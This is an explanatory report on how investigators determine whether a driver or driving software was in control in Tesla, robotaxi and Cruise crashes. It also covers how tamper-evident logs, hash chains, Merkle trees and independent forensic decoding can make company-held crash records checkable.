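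Early coverage largely followed his account. Condon (2026) reported that the technology's role was unclear, but the article's headline was *A Tesla on autopilot just killed a woman*.

Tesla responded publicly within three days. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, posted that the driver's account "makes no sense" because FSD drives slowly through neighbourhoods and this was a high-speed crash. His argument relies on how the software normally behaves, so it does not rule out a malfunction. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, was much more specific. He said the driver had overridden self-driving by pressing the accelerator to 100%, the car had reached 73 mph, and the pedal was still down after the crash. ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026) quotes both posts. It also quotes the Avila family's lawyer, Ryan Zehl, on a "collision snapshot"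 that Teslas send to the company's servers, which may explain how Tesla could describe the pedal so soon.

Investigators could check Elluswamy's claim against data from the car. With the driver's consent, they downloaded its airbag control module, which contains the EDR, along with video and data on steering, braking, acceleration and speed. They also searched his phone and consulted an investigator experienced in reconstructing Tesla crashes.

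The affidavit puts the final delivery at about 8:02 p.m. Video shows the driver walking normally back to the car, with no sign of illness. As the car left the neighbourhood, it nearly stopped at a stop sign, and he allegedly pressed the accelerator to carry it through. Soon afterwards, FSD signalled a left turn. Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash*, drawing on the criminal complaint, adds that the software had begun to steer left when he pressed the accelerator again. The steering wheel turned right, the car went straight and the pedal went to the floor. The car reached 73 mph, hit a curb and left the ground. Investigators found no braking in the last minute.

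The affidavit describes a planned left turn, but NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) describes a junction at the end of the street where traffic must turn right. These were probably different junctions. According to the court records, the final acceleration took about six seconds. A car that speeds up steadily from 15 mph to 73 mph in that time covers about 120 metres, so the missed left turn was probably well before the house.

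Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July. Two weeks later the NTSB published its preliminary findings. The driver had engaged FSD, then "manually overrode" it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and the car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. Security camera footage showed the car's path through the junction and into the house.

These findings match Tesla's claims about the pedal and the speed. Covering Katy News, a local outlet, called them independent confirmation, which is mostly fair. The NTSB cites electronic data from the vehicle rather than Tesla's statements, and the security cameras weren't Tesla's. But Tesla designed the system that measured the pedal, and both Tesla and the sheriff's office are parties to the investigation. The footage can confirm the car's path and approximate speed, but not the pedal data, because the pedal wasn't visible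 from outside the car.

### An overridden system may still be steering

Several news reports went further than the NTSB. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) attributed to the agency a finding that the acceleration "disabled" FSD. According to the headline of Condon (2026), *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, investigators had found that the car "was actually being steered by a human". The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* concluded that the finding cleared Tesla's software in this crash. The NTSB's preliminary report contains none of this. It describes FSD as engaged and overridden, and it doesn't identify who or what was steering.

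A driving system is engaged when it is switched on, overridden when a person's input takes precedence over part of its control, and disengaged when it no longer controls the car at all. An overridden system may still control other parts of the driving. For example, pressing the accelerator in a Tesla overrides the software's control of speed but doesn't necessarily stop it from steering.

*Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash*, a law professor's post on the Marquette Law School faculty blog, uses evidence from a Florida trial over an earlier Autopilot crash to explain what happens when a driver presses the accelerator. In that car, pressing it overrode the cruise control but left the automatic steering, emergency braking and collision warnings on. The post adds that FSD may behave differently. Electrek is more definite, describing the override as a way for drivers to control the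 speed while FSD continues to steer and navigate.

If Electrek is right, the software and the driver shared the driving for at least part of the approach in Katy, with the software steering and the driver controlling the speed. The software may then have stopped steering when the wheel turned right. NHTSA found that in the older Autopilot system, turning the wheel with enough force switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on. Something similar could have happened here, but the reported direction of the wheel doesn't show who or what turned it. A measurement of the force on the wheel, together with the log of FSD's state, could settle this, but the NTSB has published neither.

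The wording affects what people look for next. If FSD was disabled, there is little reason to study its behaviour in the last six seconds. If it was only overridden, investigators also need to know whether it was still steering, whether it warned the driver and whether the emergency braking could have worked. They may also ask why the driver could reach 73 mph on a residential street under FSD. The driver is still responsible either way, since FSD is a Level 2 system.

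### What a pedal reading proves

A reading of 100% means the sensor measured a fully pressed pedal. Investigators in Katy found no sign of a stuck accelerator, a misplaced floor mat or a mechanical fault. The affidavit describes the pressure as rising steadily, which fits a foot better than a mat. The driver's foot was therefore very likely on the pedal, though the reading doesn't show why.

Prosecutors allege that he acted recklessly. They point to searches on his phone from the weeks before the crash, including "Tesla FSD too timid", and the affidavit says that he pressed the accelerator several times in the neighbourhood, "overriding the default FSD speed", as TechSpot reports. This is reasonable evidence that he was impatient with the software, which would help explain why he pressed the accelerator at the stop sign. It is weaker evidence that he meant to keep the pedal on the floor until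 the car hit a house.

Electrek thinks he pressed the wrong pedal in a panic. On this theory, he had his foot over the accelerator to hurry the car through empty junctions, something alarmed him, and he pushed harder on what he believed was the brake. The EDR would record the accelerator fully pressed and the brake at zero, just as it would if he had meant to speed up, so its data cannot show which he intended.

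The driver's explanation, that he lost consciousness, has less support. Tests found no evidence of a seizure, stroke or heart attack and no alcohol or common street drugs, and he denied feeling dizzy or ill beforehand. But those tests might not detect a brief faint, and a slumping body can press a pedal and pull on a wheel. Cabin video would probably help more than additional pedal data, but KPRC mentions only the dash camera and exterior cameras in its description of the evidence.

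The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its preliminary findings may change. NHTSA is conducting a separate special crash investigation. Avila's family is suing the driver and Tesla, alleging that the driver was negligent and that Tesla's systems were defective. The pedal reading is strong evidence against the claim that FSD chose to drive at 73 mph, but the family could accept that evidence and still argue that Tesla shares the blame.

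### The empty driver's seat in Spring, Texas

In another crash near Houston five years earlier, on 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential road in Spring, hit a tree and burned, killing both men in it. KERA News (2021) reported that first responders found one man in the front passenger seat and the other in the back. Local police initially said they believed nobody had been in the driver's seat, and news outlets widely covered the crash as a possible failure of Autopilot.

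The inference from the bodies assumed that the men had not moved after the impact. Evidence against it came in May, when the NTSB (2021) reported that the owner's home security camera had filmed him getting into the driver's seat and his passenger getting in beside him. The car then travelled only about 550 feet before it left the road. At an average of 30 mph, that takes about 12 seconds, which leaves a driver very little time to climb into the back.

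The fire had destroyed the car's main data storage device and damaged the module that contained the EDR. The NTSB sent the module to its recorder laboratory and the steering wheel to its materials laboratory. With help from the module's manufacturer, the recorder laboratory repaired the EDR and downloaded its data, according to the agency's account quoted by InsideEVs. The seat sensors had registered people in both front seats, with their belts buckled, and the accelerator had been pressed as far as 98.8%.

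In October, the NTSB (2021) added that an impact had damaged the steering wheel and that the car had reached 67 mph in the last five seconds. Each piece of evidence has limits, since a heavy bag can set off a seat sensor and someone can buckle a belt over an empty seat. But neither a bag nor a buckled belt would press the accelerator, and the home video had already shown a man getting in to drive.

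That left the possibility that the man in the driver's seat had been using Autopilot. The NTSB took an identical car to the street and tried to switch it on. The cruise control worked, but the automatic steering, which Autopilot also needs, was unavailable. Fortune (2023) reports that the street had no lane lines and that the cruise control would not go above 30 mph there. The car that crashed had been going more than twice that fast. Shepardson and Jin report that a later review of the data found no use of Autopilot while the man owned the car.

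The NTSB did not publish its conclusion until February 2023. Its report, *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire*, attributes the crash to the driver's excessive speed and loss of control, due to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines. The agency concluded that the driver's seat was empty because he had probably moved to the back after the crash.

Much of the evidence in Spring did not depend on Tesla, which made it stronger in that respect than the public evidence from Katy. The first video came from a house, the module's manufacturer helped with the download, and the agency did its own testing on the road. An accelerator reading close to 100% also settled more about who or what was driving in Spring, where the driver could not have been using Autopilot's steering, than it does in Katy, where the driver had FSD on.

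### Does Autopilot switch off to hide its role?

Many people suspect Tesla of switching Autopilot off just before a crash so it can deny that Autopilot was driving. TweakTown's *Damning report claims Tesla shuts off Autopilot right before a crash* is a typical headline. The suspicion draws on NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), which examined 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. It found that, on average, Autopilot "aborted vehicle control" less than one second before the first impact.

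The timing of the switch-off would be suspicious only if it changed who was blamed, and NHTSA did not let it. The agency treated the 16 crashes as Autopilot crashes and used them to justify a more intensive investigation. Its crash reporting rules cover the 30 seconds before a crash, so a system that switches off in the last second still counts as engaged. Switching Autopilot off that late would therefore have been a poor way for Tesla to deceive the regulator.

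NHTSA also did not find that Autopilot aborted in order to conceal its role, and it did not explain why Autopilot aborted. The software may have disengaged when it finally detected an obstacle it could not handle. Forward collision warnings sounded in most of the crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half, so other safety systems were reacting at about the same time. An average can also hide a lot of variation among 16 crashes.

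The rest of the document is more damaging to Tesla than the switch-off. Where video was available, the driver could have seen the emergency scene for an average of eight seconds before impact, and Autopilot was typically in control for about seven of them. In all 11 crashes with enough data, the cars had detected hands on the wheel, which the system treats as a sign of attention, yet none of the drivers took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Nine of the 11 drivers received no alert about their attention until the last minute, and four of those nine received none at all during their final period of Autopilot use.

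So what happens in the last second usually has little to do with the cause of the crash. At 70 mph the car is then 31 metres from impact, and as the earlier example showed, a driver who takes over at that point cannot start to brake in time. But a late switch-off can still mislead the public. "Autopilot was not engaged at the moment of impact" would be true of a crash in which Autopilot had driven the car towards a parked fire engine for seven seconds. An honest statement would include when and why the system switched off.

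The later NHTSA review found another group of crashes in which a correct log entry could be misleading. In 111 of the 956 crashes, the driver seems to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering by moving the wheel, while the cruise control kept the car going. The car then drifted out of its lane. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in depth, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver switched off the automatic steering. A log would correctly show that the driver had switched it off, but the driver, who could still feel the car holding its speed, may have believed it was on.

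In those last seconds, neither the driver nor Autopilot was effectively steering. NHTSA blamed the combination of inattentive drivers and Autopilot's design. Tesla's system resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering, then switched its own steering off, whereas competing systems that the agency tested paused and resumed without any action by the driver. An investigator who relied only on the words "driver override" would have missed this design problem. Tesla agreed to a recall in December 2023, after concluding that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances.

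### When the driver is somewhere else

A remote operator makes it harder to classify who or what was in control, because federal crash reports record the automation and the type of operator in separate entries, which can conflict. The first three crashes that Tesla reported as involving a remote operator show this inconsistency.

There is little doubt that an operator was driving in two Tesla Robotaxi crashes in Austin. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces Tesla's narratives, and in both Tesla states that the operator "took over vehicle control" after a safety monitor asked for help. In July 2025, the monitor was on board and the car hit a metal fence. In January 2026, the monitor needed help with navigation. The operator took control while the car was stopped, drove straight ahead and scraped a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

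Yet Tesla reported that the automated driving system (ADS) was engaged in both crashes. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* lists the ADS as engaged in all 17 crashes from that period. Tesla's narratives also use "the Tesla ADS" to mean the whole car. In the first Austin crash, the operator "turned the ADS left", which can only mean that a person turned the car. Someone searching the reports for crashes caused by an ADS could easily count a person's mistake as the software's.

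Tesla's report on the Houston tree stump crash was its first ADS report to list the operator as "Remote", according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*. Its other reports left that entry blank or listed someone in the car.

| Crash | Tesla's description of control | Automation entry | Operator entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | A teleoperator "took over vehicle control" | Engaged | Blank, or a person in the car |
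| Austin, January 2026 | A teleoperator "took over vehicle control" | Engaged | Blank, or a person in the car |
| Houston, May 2026 | A remote assistance operator "continued to recover the vehicle" | Engaged | Remote |

The two Austin narratives clearly describe remote driving, but neither crash has the remote label. "Engaged" may be correct for them under the reporting rules if the software was on at any point in the previous 30 seconds, but neither narrative gives the time between the takeover and the impact. The Houston crash does have the remote label, but its narrative is the vaguest, and the worker may have been either steering or guiding the software.

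The narratives are therefore the better evidence of who was driving at the moment of impact in the two Austin crashes, while Houston remains unresolved. Counting by the automation entry alone would treat the car as driving itself in all 17 early crashes, although a person was driving in two of them. Leaving those two out of the software's safety record would also be misleading, because in both cases the software had got into a situation it could not handle without help.

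Waymo has a tool that could raise a similar problem. According to Electrek, Waymo told Senator Markey that it has never used remote driving, but specially trained staff can prompt a stuck car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo says it has never used this function outside training. If a car hit something after such a prompt, a staff member would have decided that it should move, and investigators would need the log of the prompt to find out whether the software could still have stopped the car.

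## How can a record kept by the company be checked?

After a crash, investigators may have to rely on records from the company's own systems, as they did for the pedal reading in Katy. An outsider who receives such a record needs to know whether it is complete and whether anyone has changed it.

### Four ways a record can fail

Sometimes the record never existed, as when an EDR saves nothing after a car hits a pedestrian. The remedy is a rule on what cars must record, backed by evidence from other vehicles and cameras. Alhabib and Yadav cite a survey of 173 crash experts, which found that investigators cannot reconstruct a considerable number of crashes involving driver assistance, mainly because they can gather so little information without the manufacturer.

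A record may also disappear. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Tesla Log Data Analysis Approach from a Digital Forensics Perspective*, examined two crashed Model X cars for South Korea's National Forensic Service. The settings they found on a memory card allowed five log files of up to 300 megabytes each, so a car that stays in use after a crash will probably overwrite its log of the crash eventually. Retention rules, switching the car off quickly and keeping a second copy elsewhere help prevent this loss. Deleted files can sometimes be recovered. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* reports that a hacker recovered a Tesla crash file marked for deletion.

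Even if the record survives, someone may alter it, for example by changing the recorded time at which the software switched off. A tamper-evident log lets a checker detect such changes, though it doesn't prevent them.

Finally, the company may release only part of the record. An extract can mislead even if every entry is genuine, for example if it begins just after the software switched off. NL Times' *Data collected by Tesla cars a goldmine for accident investigators* (2021) reports that Tesla answers a judicial summons with only the data requested. "You can't request what you don't know," said Francis Hoogendijk of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, a government laboratory. The best safeguards are a public list of everything the car records and outside investigators who can read all of it.

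### How a hash chain reveals a change

A tamper-evident log relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often called the file's fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte fingerprint whether the file is one line of text or a day of camera footage. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single character produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

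Hashing each log entry separately would not be enough, because someone could remove an entry together with its fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint therefore also covers the previous one:

H(i) = h(H(i−1), entry i)

Here h is the hash function and H(i) is the fingerprint of entry i. The first entry has no predecessor, so the log needs a fixed starting value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS" as the starting value for its log.

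Suppose a car's log has three entries: the automation switches on at 14:00:05, it switches off at 14:00:10, and the car crashes at 14:00:12. A real hash would cover the whole text of each entry, but this toy version uses only the seconds (5, 10 and 12) to keep the arithmetic short. It starts with the value 1. For each entry, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds 17 times the number of seconds and keeps the last three digits.

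| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 2 reads 14:00:07 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automation on, 14:00:05 | 31 × 1 + 17 × 5 = 116 | 116 |
| 2. Automation off, 14:00:10 | 31 × 116 + 17 × 10 = 3,766, giving 766 | 31 × 116 + 17 × 7 = 3,715, giving 715 |
| 3. Collision, 14:00:12 | 31 × 766 + 17 × 12 = 23,950, giving 950 | 31 × 715 + 17 × 12 = 22,369, giving 369 |

Suppose someone at the company changes the switch-off time to 14:00:07, so that the driver seems to have had five seconds to react instead of two. If they leave the stored fingerprints alone, a checker who recalculates entry 2 gets 715, but the log has 766. If they replace 766 with 715, entry 3 no longer matches, because the checker now gets 369 and the log has 950. To hide the change, they have to recalculate every fingerprint from entry 2 to the end of the log.

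A program can do this check automatically. The one in *AuditWeave* (2026), a system for recording how people and AI tools process business data, recalculates the whole chain and identifies the entry where it breaks. The check requires only the log file and the program.

Cutting entries off the end is harder to detect. If someone deletes the collision entry, the first two entries still form a valid chain. Only a person who already has the fingerprint 950, or who knows there were three entries, can tell that one is missing.

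### Signatures, timestamps and Merkle trees

A hash chain doesn't show who wrote it, so the car or company can add a digital signature. The signer uses a private key to sign the fingerprint, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. If each car has its own private key, a signature can tie a log to a particular car. But whoever controls the key can also sign a false log.

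A signature doesn't prove when someone made it either, since a company can set its own clock to any date. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) described a service that solves part of this problem. The client sends the service a fingerprint of the document, which keeps the document itself private. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. Each certificate also includes details from the previous client's request, so a forger would have to fake a whole series of certificates to backdate one. In the paper's alternative scheme, the fingerprint determines which other users must sign, which stops a client from choosing accomplices. *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*, a paper from the late 1990s, showed that even with chained certificates, a client who conspired with the service could backdate a document.

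Even a genuine timestamp proves only that the document existed by the stated time. If a company timestamps its crash log a week after the crash, any later change can be detected, but the company could have edited the log during that week.

A long hash chain is also slow to check, because the checker must work through every entry between the one in question and a fingerprint already on file. A Merkle tree is quicker to check. The software hashes each entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one fingerprint, called the root, remains. In a log of four entries, a company can prove that entry 3 belongs by supplying that entry, the fingerprint of entry 4 and the combined fingerprint of entries 1 and 2. The checker can then calculate the root from these and compare it with the one already on file.

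Each doubling of the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof. A log with a million entries needs about 20 fingerprints, since 2^20 is 1,048,576, and at 32 bytes each they take up 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, tested a version on 80 million entries. A proof that one entry belonged to the log took up 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. Their design can also prove that today's log still contains yesterday's log unchanged.

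Merkle trees protect privacy by letting a company prove that one entry is genuine without revealing the rest. This also means the company can still choose which entries to release. Numbering the entries helps a little, because an investigator who receives entries 4,001 and 4,003 knows to ask for 4,002.

### Why an outsider needs the fingerprint early

A company that holds the whole log and the signing keys can defeat all of these measures. It can change an entry, recalculate every later fingerprint and sign the log again, producing a file with no internal errors. In the earlier example, the false log would end in 369 instead of 950, and only someone who knew the original ending could detect the change.

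For this reason, Crosby and Wallach assume that the keeper of the log is dishonest and rely on outside auditors, who regularly receive signed fingerprints and demand proofs. The auditors also have to compare what they receive, because a dishonest keeper could maintain two versions of the log and show them to different auditors. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly points out that when a hash chain is kept on a single system, an administrator can still tamper with the stored fingerprints.

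The outsider should get the fingerprint before anyone at the company has had time to study the crash. A fingerprint sent after the company's lawyers had reviewed the log would protect whatever version they had approved. Suppose a car sends a regulator a fingerprint at the start of every minute and crashes at 14:00:12. The fingerprint from 14:00:00 protects everything recorded up to then, but not the last 12 seconds before the crash. Someone could forge those entries, which matter most, in the 48 seconds between the crash and the next fingerprint. An extra fingerprint sent at the moment of impact would close most of that gap, unless the crash broke the antenna or the car had no signal.

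Another approach is to put the private key in a tamper-resistant chip in the car, so that the company cannot sign a new version of the record on its own servers. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) consider systems that need special hardware impractical for general-purpose computers. That objection is weaker for cars, because the manufacturer already chooses the chips. But the manufacturer also writes the software that controls what the chip signs, so an outsider is still needed.

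Making a log tamper-evident takes little computing time or storage. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes such a log for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. It added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per entry. In tests on artificial data, it detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry, and every attempt to maintain two versions of the log. The results may differ in a car, but a log of changes in driving mode would have far fewer entries than an agent's log.

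### What cryptography cannot establish

A hash chain protects whatever the car writes into it, true or false. If a faulty sensor reports 30 mph when the car is going 50, the log will preserve the wrong number. To check the sensor, investigators need a separate measurement, such as one from street video.

Two company records can share an error if their data came from the same sensor. In each of the two South Korean crashes, a Model X hit a wall at high speed in a parking lot, and the driver blamed unintended acceleration. Lee and colleagues compared the log on each car's memory card with EDR data and a report from Tesla's servers. The records were consistent and showed the accelerator pressed just before both collisions. This is good evidence that nobody had altered one of the copies, but weaker evidence that the drivers pressed the pedal, because a false signal from the pedal sensor would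 probably have appeared in every record.

Cryptography also cannot show that the car logged every event. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude this from their aims, since their recorder protects only the events that reach it. The car's software might skip an event because of a bug, or because the company never programmed it to log that kind of event. If the car has to write an entry every second, a missing entry shows that recording stopped. Discovering that the car never logs a particular warning would take more work, because examiners would have to inspect the software or trigger the warning in a test and check whether it is logged.

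If a company destroys a log after lodging its fingerprint, the fingerprint still proves that the log existed, which may count against the company. But nobody can reconstruct the log from the fingerprint, which is only 32 bytes long.

### Do crash recorders need a blockchain?

A blockchain is a hash chain that several parties copy and extend together, under rules for agreeing on each new block of entries. One party cannot rewrite it alone, because the others have the old version. It therefore appeals to researchers who want crash records that don't depend on trust in the carmaker.

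*Blockchain-inspired Event Recording System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Meamari and Shen, 2018) proposes that crashed cars send a radio request to nearby vehicles. These witness vehicles broadcast what their sensors recorded, along with hashes of that data. A group of cars elsewhere in the same mobile phone cell then checks the data against the hashes. If enough of them agree, they sign a block and send it to the Department of Motor Vehicles.

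The witness vehicles are the most useful part of this design. If a car records its own speed as 20 mph and three others measure a higher speed, investigators have a reason to doubt its speed sensor, which a hash could not give them. The blockchain adds much less. The cars that check the data were not at the scene, so they can confirm only that the files match their hashes. The Department of Motor Vehicles keeps the final record and could accept signed data directly from the witness vehicles. On an empty road, investigators would have only the crashed cars' own EDRs. The paper contains no experiment, and a later survey, *Safeguarding connected autonomous vehicle communication* (2025), describes the system as a proposal.

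*Block4Forensic* (Cebe, Erdin and colleagues, 2018) proposes a different division of work, in which software in the car would send crash data to the insurer and diagnostic reports to the manufacturer. Only the hashes would go onto a blockchain run by manufacturers, insurers and repair shops, with the police keeping a copy. A manufacturer could not then alter its reports without the others noticing. However, blockchains of this kind generally need more than two thirds of the participants to be trustworthy, which would be a problem if manufacturers ran most of the computers. Cebe and colleagues did not build the system, and they acknowledge that it does not ensure the underlying data stays available. If the manufacturer lost a report, its hash would remain on the blockchain, but nobody could recover the report from it.

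More recent work has included testing, but not of crash evidence. *Scalable Hierarchical AI-Blockchain Framework for Real-Time Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a test with 100 vehicles in which the system identified 45 critical security threats and created nine blocks, taking an average of a hundredth of a second for each block. This suggests a blockchain can be fast enough, though speed was not the main doubt. In *AI-Powered Anomaly Detection with Blockchain for Real-Time Security and Reliability* (2025), the car hashes and signs its sensor data before anything reaches the blockchain. Hashing and signing would work equally well if the car sent the results to a regulator's server instead.

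For most robotaxi crashes, a signed log would be enough if its fingerprints were stored outside the company. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared several places to store them and conclude that storage nobody can overwrite is enough for a company's internal checks. If the parties have already agreed on an auditor, a timestamping service or a public append-only log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. A public blockchain becomes worthwhile when the two sides of a dispute have no outsider they both trust. Robotaxi companies already report to NHTSA and state agencies, which could receive the fingerprints. A blockchain would be more useful if crash victims suspected the regulator of helping the company.

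Cost is a weak argument against using a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated from transactions on a test network that lodging 1,000 fingerprints would cost $2.30. At that price, a company could combine the logs of all its cars in one Merkle tree and lodge the root every minute for about $3.30 a day, though storing the logs would cost more.

### Reading the data without the company

Fingerprints show whether a file has changed, but investigators still need a way to read the file. They can usually buy a reader for an EDR. Cebe and colleagues also mention iVe, a commercial product from Berla that retrieves data from a car's entertainment and communication systems.

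Investigators who have the equipment to read an EDR sometimes still depend on the manufacturer. To read a Tesla's EDR, they connect Tesla's cable and software to the car, then upload the resulting file to Tesla's server, which returns a PDF report. Lee and colleagues objected that nobody could guarantee the reliability of a result that depends on the company's server. In one crash they studied, fire had damaged the EDR, so they copied the data directly from its memory chip. They uploaded the copy, but the server returned no report, probably because the file was structured differently from a normal download.

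They got around this by using published Tesla reports. The last page of each report contains the raw data, so they could compare it with the translated values and work out the code. They also found what appeared to be a copy of the EDR data on the car's memory card.

In 2021, the Netherlands Forensic Institute announced that it had decoded the driving logs in Tesla cars, which cover speed, steering, braking, the accelerator and the operation of Autopilot. The car may keep some of these data for over a year, depending on how the owner uses it, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch forensic lab says it has decoded Tesla's driving data* (2021). The institute worked out the format from the files and the car's software, then checked its results against signals recorded from the car's internal network. The European Transport Safety Council's *Dutch data extraction breakthrough could lead to better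 road crash investigations* (2021) reports that in tests with a Model S, the logged speed was accurate to within about 1 km/h. It also describes a fatal Dutch crash that the logs helped to explain. The driver had switched on only the adaptive cruise control, did not notice that lane keeping was off, and became distracted. The car then drifted into the other lane.

The Netherlands Forensic Institute published its methods and software as *Tesla logs*, so other laboratories can test them. It warns that the tools are incomplete, but it has found no discrepancies between the logs and the data that Tesla provided. This is real evidence that Tesla did not alter the data. It doesn't settle whether Tesla released everything relevant, and the institute found far more data than investigators had known about.

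Encryption and proprietary formats limit this kind of work. Tesla encrypts its data to protect trade secrets and drivers' privacy, according to The Record's *Dutch forensic lab decrypts Tesla's driving safety data*. These reasons are legitimate, but encryption makes outsiders dependent on the company. Software updates can make a decoder obsolete, and Lee and colleagues found that the newer of their two cars no longer had the folder of EDR data on its memory card. A robotaxi's detection and planning logs would probably be even harder to decode.

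Extraction can also damage the evidence. Mayer (2026), in *The Role of Vehicles in Digital Forensic Investigations*, notes that removing a memory chip can yield a lot of data but may be irreversible. Disconnecting the car from the mobile network prevents remote deletion, but it may interrupt logging or block access to data on the company's servers. Once investigators have a file, they should hash it immediately so that any later change can be detected, and keep a chain of custody recording who handles it.

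### Who should hold the data?

An outside body could hold only the fingerprints, keep a full copy of the data, or examine the recording system. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it protects against | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company lodges fingerprints with a regulator or timestamping service | Later changes to the log | The company could lose the log or release only part of it |
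| The company gives an outside custodian a copy of the crash data | Later changes and deletion | The company could choose what to copy |
| The car sends crash data directly to the custodian | Later changes, deletion and selective release of those data | The car might not record or send something important |
| Investigators extract the data from the car | Selective release, if they can decode everything | The car may have overwritten the data, or the company may have more on its servers |
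| A regulator tests the recording system before approving the car | Inaccurate sensors and events that the software fails to log | A later update could change the system |

Sending data directly from the car is the strongest of these arrangements for crash evidence, because the company cannot select or edit the data first. Alhabib and Yadav describe proposals for "neutral" servers that collect vehicle data on behalf of repair firms and others. If the manufacturer supplies the data, such a server can preserve it, but the server's operator cannot tell whether the manufacturer left anything out. In another scheme in their review, the car uploads its EDR data to a separate cloud server as well as to the manufacturer, and sends nearby vehicles evidence that it has done so.

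*Towards Lightweight and Privacy-preserving Data Provision in Digital Forensics for Driverless Taxi* (2024) proposes a system in which the taxi, roadside equipment and pedestrians' phone apps all quickly upload data to a trusted authority, such as a court, after a crash. Because different companies own these sources, one company could not easily control the whole record.

The main practical obstacle is the size of the sensor data. One proposal that Alhabib and Yadav mention would save the data from 30 seconds before a crash to 10 seconds after it. At the data rates they give for cameras and lidar, those 40 seconds would take up 1.2 to 4.4 gigabytes. Over a mobile connection of 50 megabits a second, the upload would take roughly 3 to 12 minutes, and a damaged car might not stay online that long. The car could send the 32-byte fingerprint first, then the control log, and the sensor data last.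 If the connection failed, investigators could recover the rest from the car and check it against the fingerprint.

A custodian would also receive footage of passengers and bystanders. Encrypting each part of the file with a different key would let investigators open only what they need, as Bindschaedler and colleagues propose for AI agents. But if the company held the only keys, it could block an investigation by withholding them. A court or regulator would need a copy of the keys, or the power to demand them.

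According to *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, RDW assessed how Tesla had collected its data and carried out extensive investigations of its own before approving the driver-assistance system for the Netherlands. Tests like these could reveal that a car misreports its speed or fails to log a warning. But RDW's approval cannot show who was driving in a particular crash, and anyone relying on its tests after a crash would first have to check that the car was running the software RDW had examined.

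## What happened when companies left out what their records showed?

Tamper-evident logs protect against a company that changes its records, but altered data was not the main problem in two well-documented disputes over crash records. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a complete video of a crash in San Francisco but did not tell regulators about the worst part. Tesla received a data file about a fatal crash in Florida moments after it happened, but later said it did not have the data.

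### What Cruise knew by the next morning

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman who had stepped into a San Francisco crosswalk against a red light. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, found that the software had detected and tracked the woman correctly before the impact. The software then classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Cruise said a mapping error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

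The most detailed account of what Cruise knew comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the state agencies that regulate robotaxis.

Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video showing that the Nissan had hit the woman first. Early news stories left out the Nissan, and Cruise's executives became preoccupied with correcting them. One wrote that the company was "under siege". At 12:16 a.m. the press team drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", not yet knowing that this was false.

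Evidence of the dragging already existed. A contractor at the scene had seen blood two to three car lengths from where the car stopped and had photographed the trail. Those photos were in a Cruise database by 2:23 a.m. The car's full 45-second video from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until it had processed the rest of the car's data more than four hours later.

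The first widely shared warning came from an engineer. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, looked at data the car had sent to the company's remote assistance centre and worked out that the car had probably moved one or two car lengths with the woman underneath. He posted this at 3:45 a.m. in a chat channel with 77 employees.

More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6:00 a.m. where the dragging came up. Senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45 and considered correcting the company's public statement. They decided not to because, one participant recalled, Cruise would "lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". Press staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon, and ABC News published it.

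### "The video speaks for itself"

Cruise planned to be more open with regulators. During the night, its government affairs staff had asked for a clip that ended when the woman landed in front of the car. Once they had the full video, they decided to show it instead, so that NHTSA could not accuse them of "hiding the ball". Wood was to outline the crash, play the video and answer questions.

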